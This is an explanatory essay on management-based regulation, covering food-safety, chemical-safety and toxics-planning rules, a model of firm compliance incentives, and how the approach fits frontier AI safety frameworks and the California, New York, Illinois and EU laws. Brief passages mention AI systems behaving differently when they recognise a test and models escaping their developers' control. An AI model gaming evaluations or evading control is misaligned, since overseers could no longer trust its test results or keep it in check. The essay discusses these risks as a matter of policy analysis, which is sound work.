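# Management-based regulation and its application to AI safety frameworks

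## What management-based regulation is and when it suits a problem

Management-based regulation requires firms to study the risks their operations create, write plans for managing those risks and, in most versions, carry out the plans. The government does not specify the technology a firm must use or the result it must reach. Food processors, chemical plants and large users of toxic substances work under rules of this type. Coglianese and Lazer named the approach and gave it its standard analysis in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003).

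Before their article appeared in *Law & Society Review*, scholars had usually treated the choice of rule as a choice between two options. Technology-based regulation prescribes particular equipment, methods or steps. Performance-based regulation sets a measurable result and leaves the means to the firm. Pollution taxes and tradeable permits, which had a large literature of their own, mostly belong with performance rules, since the regulator has to measure a firm's emissions to work out the tax or count the permits. Regulators of Australian workplaces, American mines and British railways had also been telling firms to plan, apparently without copying one another. A few scholars had described these cases, but hardly anyone had asked when such a rule would work better than the other two. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, later wrote that environmental policy had treated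 the firm as a black box, requiring certain equipment or limiting emissions but leaving managers to run the plant as they chose.

### Planning, acting and output

Coglianese and Lazer divide what a firm does into three stages: planning, acting and output. Output includes the goods the firm sells and its effects on others, such as dirty air or injured workers. Unregulated firms tend to cause too much harm, and all regulation ultimately aims to reduce it. Types of rule differ in the stage they target. A rule that every tank must have a certain valve is technology-based and targets acting. A cap on sulphur dioxide is performance-based and targets output. A management-based rule targets planning by requiring the firm to work out what could go wrong in its own plant and decide what to do about it.

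All management-based rules include a planning mandate, a legal duty to analyse risks and write a plan. The rule normally lists what the plan must contain, such as identified hazards, actions to reduce them, procedures for monitoring and correction, staff training, and a way to evaluate the plan itself. Most rules also include an implementation mandate, a legal duty to carry out the plan. Some regulators approve plans in advance or send in auditors.

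Disclosure rules are a borderline case. Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure as an elementary form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers notice and reduce the harm they cause. If a rule is meant simply to inform the public, they regard disclosure as the rule's goal and not as a separate kind of instrument. The rules that interest them go much further and require plans and procedures based on the information.

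### How three such rules work

The main example is food safety. For most of the twentieth century, American inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that is of little use against bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a system in which firms identify hazards and control them at chosen points in production. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) imposed similar rules on seafood and later on juice.

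Under the guidelines on the FDA website, a firm first assembles a team, describes the food, its distribution and its intended consumers, and draws a flow diagram of the process. It then does a hazard analysis, identifying what could make the food unsafe at each stage after the food enters the plant and assessing how likely that is. Next, it picks its critical control points, the places in the process where it can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a critical limit for each. A plant that cooks meat, for instance, might make the cooking step a control point and set a minimum temperature as its limit.

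The plan also states how, and how often, the firm will check each control point against its limit. The firm decides in advance what it will do when a reading falls outside the limit: find and remove the cause, bring the point back under control, act to prevent a recurrence, and keep the affected product off the market. It must have a way to judge whether the whole plan works, and it must keep extensive records for itself and for inspectors. The guidelines, which the HACCP Alliance (2022) also distributes, list seven principles and describe prevention as the most important goal.

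The firm, not the government, chooses the control points, limits and equipment. Regulators publish non-binding guides with examples of hazards and responses. USDA inspectors may read the plan and the records, take samples and watch the production line. A meat plant can start using its plan without approval, but it breaks the law if it ships contaminated food or if the plan turns out not to meet the requirements.

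Chemical safety rules have much the same structure. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators sought new ways to prevent such disasters, and in 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its standard for "process safety management". A firm that holds more than a set amount of a listed chemical must analyse each process separately and rank the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk and the record of past incidents. It must then identify possible safeguards and write operating procedures for normal running and for emergencies. It must certify the procedures every year and audit its compliance every three years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to protect people outside the plant. Coglianese and Nash write that this rule requires managers to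 inventory their hazardous chemicals, develop scenarios of catastrophic accidents, and write and implement a prevention plan. One management system can satisfy both agencies, and EPA inspectors may visit unannounced to check whether a firm has a plan and follows it.

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires firms to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but not to carry out their plans. Coglianese and Nash trace the law to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic contamination. By the late 1980s, an environmental group seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of chemicals, and industry negotiated this one instead. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace how the chemicals move through their facilities, write a plan for using less, have a state-authorised planner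 certify it, and report to the state. The law sets no reduction targets, and neighbours cannot read the plans because they are treated as proprietary. The state is counting on firms to find, as they plan, reductions that they will want to make for their own benefit.

### A test with two dimensions

Coglianese and Lazer treat the choice between instruments as a question of cost. If a government could devise and enforce rules at no cost, any instrument would work, because it could write a technology rule of infinite detail, tax every harm at exactly its social cost, or judge every firm's plan without error. Real regulators have to pay for research, monitoring and enforcement, so they should prefer the instrument that reaches a given goal at the lowest total cost to themselves and the firms. In the 2003 model, which instrument that is depends on two features of the problem.

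One feature is how costly it is for the government to measure the harm, or something that tracks the harm closely. Carbon dioxide emissions are cheap to measure because a regulator can calculate them from what goes into a plant, without a detector on the chimney. The other feature is how alike and how stable the regulated firms are. A sector is homogeneous if most firms run similar operations at any given time and their technology changes little, and heterogeneous if operations vary between firms or over time. Even a few near-identical companies would be a poor target for fixed technical rules if their methods changed every year.

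| | Firms alike and stable | Firms varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | Technology-based or performance-based | Performance-based |
| **Harm costly to measure** | Technology-based | Management-based |

When the government can measure the harm cheaply, a performance standard is generally the better choice, because each firm can look for its own least expensive way to meet it. When firms are alike, the regulator can find one good technical solution and require all of them to use it. This stops working as firms become more different, because the same equipment is excessive in one plant and inadequate in another. Firms that must install it also have less reason to look for something better.

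In the lower right corner of the table, neither familiar instrument works. The regulator cannot prescribe the right action, because it differs from plant to plant, and cannot hold firms to a result that it has no practical way to measure. Managers, however, know how their equipment breaks and where their staff make mistakes, and they notice changes in the plant before an inspector could. This informational advantage, which grows the more plants differ, is the core of the argument for management-based regulation. Firms will not necessarily use their knowledge for the public's benefit, because searching for hazards costs money and the private gains may not cover the cost. A planning mandate requires them to search, but the public benefits only if the regulator has penalties and incentives strong enough to make firms plan seriously and act on what they find.

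All three American programmes fit this case fairly well. Laboratories can test meat for bacteria, but perishable products sometimes have to ship before the results arrive, and contamination can vary so much within a lot that one sample is weak evidence about the rest. There was no simple test for the safe handling of chemicals, and accidents are rare. The firms are also numerous and varied. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, OSHA's standard covered more than 25,000 facilities and the EPA's more than 15,000. Even in a trade as narrow as fruit juice, the FDA found that no two processors used the same source of materials or the same processing technique.

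Coglianese and Lazer say the test holds only when other things are equal. Management-based regulation may also be justified outside the cases the test picks out, for instance where requiring good management would reduce harm more than any available technology, even in a homogeneous industry. Within those cases, a rule can reduce harm and still cost more than the reduction is worth. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) also lists two preconditions: a regulator able to audit and motivate compliance, and firms with the capacity to plan, assess and act.

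A regulator can combine instruments. The USDA added performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its HACCP rule, although testing would have been too slow and patchy to rely on alone. A large problem may also have some parts that are easy to measure and others that are not, and the regulator can then judge which instrument suits each part. In high-hazard industries, rules that require management systems usually operate alongside rules aimed at specific sources of risk.

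The conditions that favour management-based regulation also make it hard for the government to say what good management is. An inspector who cannot measure the harm cannot check a plan against its results, and where every plant is different, comparing one plant's plan with another's helps less. The inspector can fairly easily establish that a plan exists and that the firm follows it. Judging whether the plan is good enough requires an adequacy standard, an external test of the plan's quality, which is hardest to write where the other instruments have already failed.

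### Other names for the approach

Coglianese and Lazer list several earlier terms for roughly what they call management-based regulation: "enforced self-regulation" (used by John Braithwaite in 1982), "mandated self-regulation", "reflexive" regulation, and "process-based" or "systems-based" standards. Coglianese and Nash also use a broader term, management-based *strategies*, which also covers voluntary schemes and private demands, such as Ford's requirement that its suppliers adopt an environmental management system.

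The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a study of high-hazard industries for an American safety regulator, sorts rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). Technology rules are "micro-means", performance rules are "micro-ends", legal liability for accidents is "macro-ends", and management-based regulation is "macro-means". Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, use "management-based" and "macro-means" interchangeably. The scheme makes clear that management-based rules still prescribe a means, which talk of flexibility tends to obscure. A firm may choose its own valves, but it may not skip the risk analysis, and in that respect the rule is as prescriptive as any other. The expert committee behind the framework also found professionals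 using "performance-based" for rules of this type, a label The Regulatory Review considers a mistake because the rules do not require any particular level of performance.

"Meta-regulation" is the least settled term. Broadly, it means government oversight of how firms regulate themselves, and Coglianese (2020) notes in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* that it is sometimes used as a synonym for management-based regulation. *What is meta-regulation?* gives a narrower and probably better-known use, in which a business writes its own rules and submits them to a regulator for approval. *It runs in the family* (2010) classes both meta-regulation and management-based regulation as "process-oriented regulation", and links meta-regulation to Christine Parker's more ambitious idea of regulation oriented towards learning.

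### Frontier AI safety frameworks

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the usual contents. Most frameworks concentrate on a few dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in harmful ways. The developer explains how it will test for the relevant abilities, often by having a team probe the model for weaknesses, and defines thresholds or risk tiers.

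The framework attaches "if-then commitments" to the thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use. A HACCP plan similarly pairs a critical limit with a corrective action. As of early 2026, OpenAI's framework had a "High" tier that required safeguards and security controls, and a "Critical" tier at which OpenAI would halt further development until its protections met a stricter standard. NVIDIA's framework used a risk score to determine how senior the approver had to be. The frameworks also differ in how often developers test and how much margin they leave below a threshold. Unlike frameworks in aviation and nuclear power, few of them state in numbers how much risk is acceptable.

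## What makes a firm plan honestly and carry out its plan

Because a firm may lose money by acting on what it knows about its hazards, Coglianese and Lazer model compliance as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan. Once it has a plan and can see what the plan would cost, it decides whether to carry it out. The model uses five quantities, all counted from the firm's side:

- Cp is the cost of planning, which the firm knows at the start.
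- M is the firm's payoff from implementing its plan, after costs. It is negative if the firm would lose money, and the firm learns it only by planning.
- E(M) is the expected value of M, meaning what the firm thinks, before it plans, that the payoff will be.
- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
- P2 is the expected penalty for planning but not implementing.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the firm will have to pay it. If the regulator fines one offender in twenty $1 million, the expected penalty is $50,000. A regulator can therefore raise P1 or P2 by catching more offenders or by punishing them more heavily.

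### The two decisions

It is easiest to start with the later decision. By then the firm has already spent Cp, so that cost no longer matters. If the firm implements the plan it gets M, and if it does not it expects to lose P2. It therefore implements if:

M > −P2

A firm that stands to gain from its plan will carry it out without pressure, but one that stands to lose $200,000 will do so only if P2 is more than $200,000.

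At the earlier decision, a firm that does not plan expects to lose P1. A firm that plans expects E(M) and pays Cp. It therefore plans if:

E(M) − Cp > −P1

P1 has to be larger than what the firm expects to lose by planning. E(M) already accounts for what the firm will do later. With no regulator, the firm drops any plan that would lose money, so only profitable possibilities count towards E(M). If a regulator can force the firm to act on its plan, unprofitable possibilities count too.

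### Four scenarios

The signs of E(M) − Cp and M, before any penalties, give four scenarios, each of which needs a different mandate.

| Scenario | E(M) − Cp | M | Mandate needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | Positive | None | Voluntary environmental management schemes |
| B | Negative | Positive | Planning | The Massachusetts toxics law |
| C | Positive | Negative | Implementation | Firms that look for savings and find costly ways to cut pollution |
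| D | Negative | Negative | Planning and implementation | HACCP |

Scenario A is the theory behind the European Commission's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, which sets voluntary guidelines. Pollution can be a sign of waste, so a firm that looks for pollution may also find waste, and many firms have joined. Since nobody forces them to implement their plans, some may have joined only for the publicity.

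In scenario B, the firm doesn't expect planning to be worthwhile, but once it has planned, it gains from acting on whatever it finds. The regulator only has to get the firm to plan, which it can do with a penalty or with a subsidy, such as free training or expert advice. It may not need to judge the plan itself. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that evidence of effort may be enough, such as evidence that the firm hired people with the right training and studied the causes of its hazards.

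A firm in scenario C plans willingly because it hopes to save money. It then finds a measure that is worth its cost only if the public's gains are counted along with the firm's. The regulator has to make the firm carry out the measure. To do that, it needs to see the firm's data, understand them well enough to tell whether the plan fits them, and check the work. Punishing falsified data, protecting whistleblowers and measuring some things independently all help.

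Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common. Food plants have some reason to keep their products safe, but it is hard to trace an illness to one plant, so a careless plant avoids much of the cost of the illnesses it causes. In this scenario, the regulator has to oversee both planning and implementation. If it cannot judge the planning, firms will implement plans that keep their own costs down. If it can judge only the planning, firms will not carry out costly plans, however good they are.

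### A worked example

Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, and a 90% chance that it will find nothing worth doing. Its expected benefit from planning, E(M), is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000. If planning costs $50,000, the firm expects a net gain of $50,000, so it plans without a mandate.

Coglianese and Lazer then add a regulator who can make the firm act on what it finds. There is now also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. This lowers the expected payoff, E(M), by $200,000 to −$100,000. With the same $50,000 planning cost, the firm expects to lose $150,000 by planning, so it will plan only if P1 exceeds that amount. If the regulator catches one non-planner in ten, the actual penalty has to be more than $1.5 million. With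 a smaller penalty, the firm won't plan, and the public gets neither the $2 million measure nor any benefit from the profitable change, which the firm might have found and made if the regulator had not intervened.

The example assumes that the regulator can force the spending, which in the model means that P2 is more than $2 million. Otherwise, the firm would rather take the penalty. If P2 is only $300,000, the costly finding lowers the expected payoff, E(M), by just $30,000, to $70,000. The firm still plans and makes the profitable change if it finds one, but it doesn't carry out the costly measure. If P2 is $1 million, E(M) is zero. The firm no longer plans voluntarily, and it wouldn't carry out the costly measure even if it did plan. A moderate penalty for ignoring a plan can therefore do more harm than a weak one, unless the regulator also penalises firms for not planning.

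### Why a firm may not look, tell or promise much

The example shows how a mandate to implement can discourage planning. A scenario C firm, which would have planned willingly, can turn into a scenario D firm once it expects the regulator to enforce its findings. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that an implementation mandate needs at least some planning requirements, even if only to make the firm's planning visible.

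Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, found another reason for a firm not to look for its own violations. In their model, a firm has to pay for an investigation before it can fix a violation, and the investigation makes the regulator more likely to learn of the violation, because it creates documents and gives employees something to report. For example, the brewer Coors carried out a costly review of its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. When Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would otherwise never have known about.

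An ordinary fine does not solve this. Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator detects a violation 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it has not. If the violation does $1 million of harm, a fine of about $3.3 million gives a firm that knows about the violation the right incentive, because its expected fine equals the harm. A firm that has not investigated expects to pay only about $500,000. If the repair costs $700,000, society is better off with the repair, but the firm is better off not knowing about the violation. If the repair costs more than the harm, it is not worth making, and investigating only doubles the firm's expected fine.

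Requiring firms to disclose what they find can discourage them from investigating risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can choose how much to learn about the dangers of their products. In the model, mandatory disclosure benefits consumers for any given amount of knowledge. But firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results.

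A firm that has looked for hazards can also leave some out of its plan. Coglianese and Lazer point out that it gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot, particularly one with no cheap remedy. This is a difficulty for management-based regulation, because the hazards that only the firm can see are also the easiest for it to hide.

Firms may also report their violations selectively. The EPA reduces fines for firms that find, report and promptly correct their own violations. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared these violations with the ones the agency found through its standard enforcement. Reporting or record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17.0% of those the agency found. This difference is consistent with firms reporting mainly minor violations, and the fines the EPA proposed before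 any discount also suggest that the self-reported violations were less serious. But the policy excludes violations that caused or might cause serious harm, so the self-reported group would lean toward minor violations even if every firm were candid.

A firm can also look carefully, hide nothing and still promise very little. In the model, the firm discovers M, but it also has some control over M because it writes the plan. If it includes only cheap measures, M will be close to zero, and even a small P2 will make it comply. To prevent this, the regulator has to apply P1 to poor plans as well as missing ones, which requires a standard for judging whether a plan is adequate.

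### Rewarding firms that look

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining firms more if they have not investigated, so that a firm can no longer expect to pay less in fines by staying ignorant. In the example above, the fine for $1 million of harm would stay at $3.3 million for a firm that had investigated and rise to about $6.7 million for one that had not, so both would expect to pay $1 million.

The regulator usually cannot see how hard a firm has looked for violations, so it must rely on indirect evidence. If internal documents helped to expose a violation, the firm had probably been investigating, and the regulator can fine it less. The regulator can also consider whether the firm reported the violation itself, although firms may disclose small problems to draw attention away from large ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest an extra fine for harms that the firm would have chosen to fix had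 it known about them. This reverses the usual practice of punishing a firm more severely if it knew about a problem and did nothing.

Many American states chose to protect firms instead. Some made a firm's internal audit documents privileged, which kept them out of court, and some also gave firms immunity from penalties for violations they reported. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across the states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution. Sweeping immunity increased it, because firms had less reason to prevent pollution. Some leniency towards firms that audit themselves therefore seems to help, as long as they still face consequences for the harm itself.

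### How specific the planning rules are

Even well-chosen penalties are of little use if the regulator cannot tell good planning from bad. Coglianese and Lazer describe the regulator as a "meta-manager" that steers how firms manage themselves. It must decide, for example, how much detail to put in the rule.

The Massachusetts regulations require firms to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The EPA's rule on chemical accidents is much more detailed. Written procedures for each process must cover eight subjects, including start-up, emergency shutdown, equipment inspections and what happens if operators depart from the normal steps. Firms must also give workers refresher training at least every three years.

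A vague rule is hard to enforce consistently because neither the firm nor the inspector can be sure what counts as an "appropriate" procedure. An inspector who has grown too close to a firm can also interpret the ambiguity in the firm's favour. More detailed rules are harder to evade but leave firms less flexibility, and a regulator that specifies every step has returned to technology-based regulation.

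Regulators often compromise by adding non-binding guidance to a general rule, as the FDA does for HACCP. A seafood processor can still use control measures other than those the FDA suggests if they are equally safe, but it has to establish scientifically that they are adequate. The danger is that firms come to treat the guidance as binding, since following it is the safest way to satisfy an inspector.

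### Whether plans need approval in advance

A regulator can approve each plan before the firm uses it, keep plans on file without approving them, or read them only during an inspection or after an accident. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Canada required advance approval for fish processors' plans and the United States did not. They attributed the difference to the FDA having fewer resources for the job than its Canadian counterpart.

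Advance approval is most useful where the rule is vague, because the firm finds out what the regulator will accept before it spends money on the plan. Approval also makes it harder for the firm to treat planning as a formality, and it lets officials pass on what they have learned from other firms. In scenario B, where the firm mainly needs help finding improvements it will want to make anyway, such advice may do more good than a threat.

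But approving plans takes staff, and the regulator still has to inspect the plant afterwards to see whether the firm does what it promised. With thousands of sites, the cost can be prohibitive. In a changing industry, a slow review may also force a firm to keep using an outdated plan. Reviewing plans after they take effect is cheaper, but a bad plan may be in use for years before anyone notices.

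### Who inspects

How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are checking. An occasional visit is enough to check that a firm has installed refrigeration equipment, because the equipment will still be there next month. But a firm may clean its work surfaces only when an inspector is present, so checking for cleanliness requires inspectors to be there almost all the time. Permanent inspectors are also easier to justify in large plants, which is one reason the USDA kept staff in meat plants while the FDA visited fish processors about once a year. Between visits, inspectors depend on the firm's own records, and the firm has little reason to record things that could lead to a penalty.

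Governments can hand some of this work to private auditors. An auditor who specialises in one kind of plant may know it better than a government inspector, and the firm pays for the audit. McAllister (2012), in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, adds that an agency can then concentrate on a few accredited auditors instead of many firms. Even voluntary audits can help the agency decide where to send its own inspectors, since firms that decline an audit may be riskier.

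The weakness is that the firm is the auditor's customer, so a strict auditor risks losing business to a lenient one. The regulator has to work out whether the firm complied and, if it didn't, whether the auditor should have noticed. McAllister also worries that agencies will lose expertise, because they learn how their rules work by checking compliance themselves. An agency that receives only a yes or a no from the auditor learns very little. She argues that the government has to audit the auditors, with rules on who may be an auditor, how firms select auditors and how auditors do their work.

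Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested changes to this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. State rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the pollution readings. Independent teams repeated the measurements and found that 29% of the audits under the existing system had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

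The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee high enough to cover the real cost of the work. Independent teams rechecked a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Pollution from these plants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants. Because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

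In Duflo and colleagues' study, a second team could check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney. Many regulators of management lack this advantage. An auditor's verdict on a hazard analysis is harder to check, because another expert has to go through the plant and judge what the firm should have found.

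## How far the model fits frontier AI and its safety laws

More than twenty years after the original article, Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum applied the model to AI. They object to the common call for "guardrails", meaning fixed rules about how developers must build a system or what results it must achieve. They argue that guardrails are useful on a road whose course the builders know, but AI travels on too many roads, and the roads keep changing. They would instead require firms to keep their systems on a "leash", which allows movement but needs a person to hold it.

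### The case for leashes

AI systems vary in what they do and how developers make them. Some only detect skin cancer or recommend films, while a large language model will attempt almost anything a user asks. Developers choose different network designs, data and training methods, and changes in training can greatly alter how a model performs. Because of this variation, a fixed rule can fail to prevent the harm it was written for. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model could still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban might stop the developer from finding and correcting the problem.

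Under Coglianese and Crum's approach, a firm's plan would set out what its system is for and how it could fail or cause harm, and the firm would keep checking the system after release. The rule could also require particular practices, such as attacking the system to find its weaknesses. Because firms may comply only superficially, Coglianese and Crum want regulators or other outsiders to audit them. They cite a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona street in 2018, and suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. If a type of system has caused trouble before, for instance by leaking sensitive information, the regulator could require closer monitoring or its own approval of the firm's plan.

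Coglianese and Crum also accept some fixed rules. A car's AI-assisted brakes can be tested in the same way as any other brakes, and a rule could require a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks how to harm themselves. Such rules deal with problems that regulators already understand, while the firm uses its management system to look for the others.

Their main examples of harm are car crashes, social media that may contribute to suicide, and biased classification software. They discuss foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, but their subject is AI as a whole, not mainly catastrophic risk. Whether their argument applies to frontier developers depends on how much those firms differ from one another or change over time, and on whether a regulator can measure the harm.

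### Few firms, fast change

Frontier laws cover far fewer firms than the food and chemical rules do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a proposal for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is also meant for only a handful of developers.

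No regulator could learn how each of the 25,000 chemical sites regulated by OSHA worked. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so a regulator with enough expert staff could study each one and write requirements to suit it. Differences between developers are therefore a weak reason to leave the details to them.

A better reason to use management-based regulation for frontier AI is that the technology changes over time. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, this led a White House that had opposed AI regulation to consider government review of models before release. CSIS adds that existing voluntary frameworks were not designed to anticipate such a model. Developers' own plans can therefore fall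 behind too, but a developer can revise its plan much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

Developers also know things that outsiders do not, even when there are only a few developers. They use new models internally before releasing them, and ARI points to evidence that a model can become dangerously capable during that period. The small number of firms does make close supervision more practical. Approving plans in advance would be prohibitively expensive for thousands of plants but might be affordable for five or ten companies.

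### Whether capability tests can measure the harm

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Such events are too rare for a regulator to judge a developer by counting them, because even a careless developer could go years without one.

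A regulator might instead measure what models can do. Coglianese and Lazer's test requires only a measure that tracks the harm closely, and developers already test for dangerous abilities. A performance standard could, for example, forbid the release of any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon in a set test, and let developers decide how to pass. Test results are available before release, and a second team can repeat the test. ARI's proposal moves in this direction. Developers would have to express their thresholds as model behaviour or test results, and government teams would test the models.

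Coglianese and Crum expect performance tests to be harder to apply to foundation models than to brakes because people use the models in so many ways. The harm a model causes also depends on the safeguards around it, who has access to it, and whether someone can steal its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. A low score may mean only that the testers used the wrong prompts. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in use. Developers also have a reason to train for the test if the regulator always uses the same one.

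Capability tests are therefore more useful for triggering duties than for proving that a model is safe. A bad result is a good reason to demand more safeguards, but passing is weaker evidence that the developer needs none. ARI would combine tests with inspections of the developer's practices. Tests can show that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, and inspections can also catch a developer that never ran its tests.

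### From principles to rules

A lawmaker who chooses this approach must still decide how specific to make the requirements. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous abilities using a set protocol. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better. The right balance can differ between requirements and change over time.

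"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends starting mainly with principles, while regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them and governments urgently build up expertise. It suggests that the requirements should probably become more rule-based as practice matures.

In their proposal, Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve these practices but have incentives that differ from the public's. They also assume that regulators, despite their limited expertise, are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules from the start.

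Principle-based regulation is distinct from management-based regulation. A law can require a result ("be safe") or planning ("assess your risks and write a plan"), and it can state either requirement as a broad principle or a detailed rule. American states have mostly adopted the general duties without the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues wanted alongside them.

### What the regimes require

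Under the voluntary frameworks, developers promise to assess their risks and act on the results, but no planning or implementation mandate binds them. SB 53 imposes both mandates on large developers. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally.

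The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about these risks and protects employees who report serious dangers.

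SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively. But the developer sets the thresholds and decides what is adequate. The developer must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, though it does not have to use any. CSIS reports that legislators added a duty to use outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

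New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is very similar to California's law. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had secured an agreement to change it because she thought its duties were too broad and not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which bring the law closer to California's.

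The New York law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates a developer-funded office within the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. New York can therefore make the duties more specific over time, but the Act does not expressly tell the office to decide what level of safety is sufficient.

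Illinois goes further on verification by requiring an annual independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit and framework duties begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and can see unredacted documents. The developer may not make payment depend on the findings, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

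The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat before researchers changed it.

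The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more models than the state laws and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. According to Schuett and colleagues, the main duties of providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" are to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out a way to comply and includes a safety and security framework. The Act does not mandate outside evaluations, according to CSIS, but the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

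| Regime | Must plan | Must carry out plan | Outside audit | External adequacy standard | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary frameworks | No, promised | No, promised | No | No | None |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | Yes | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois (framework and audit from 2028) | Yes | Yes | Yes, of compliance | No | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
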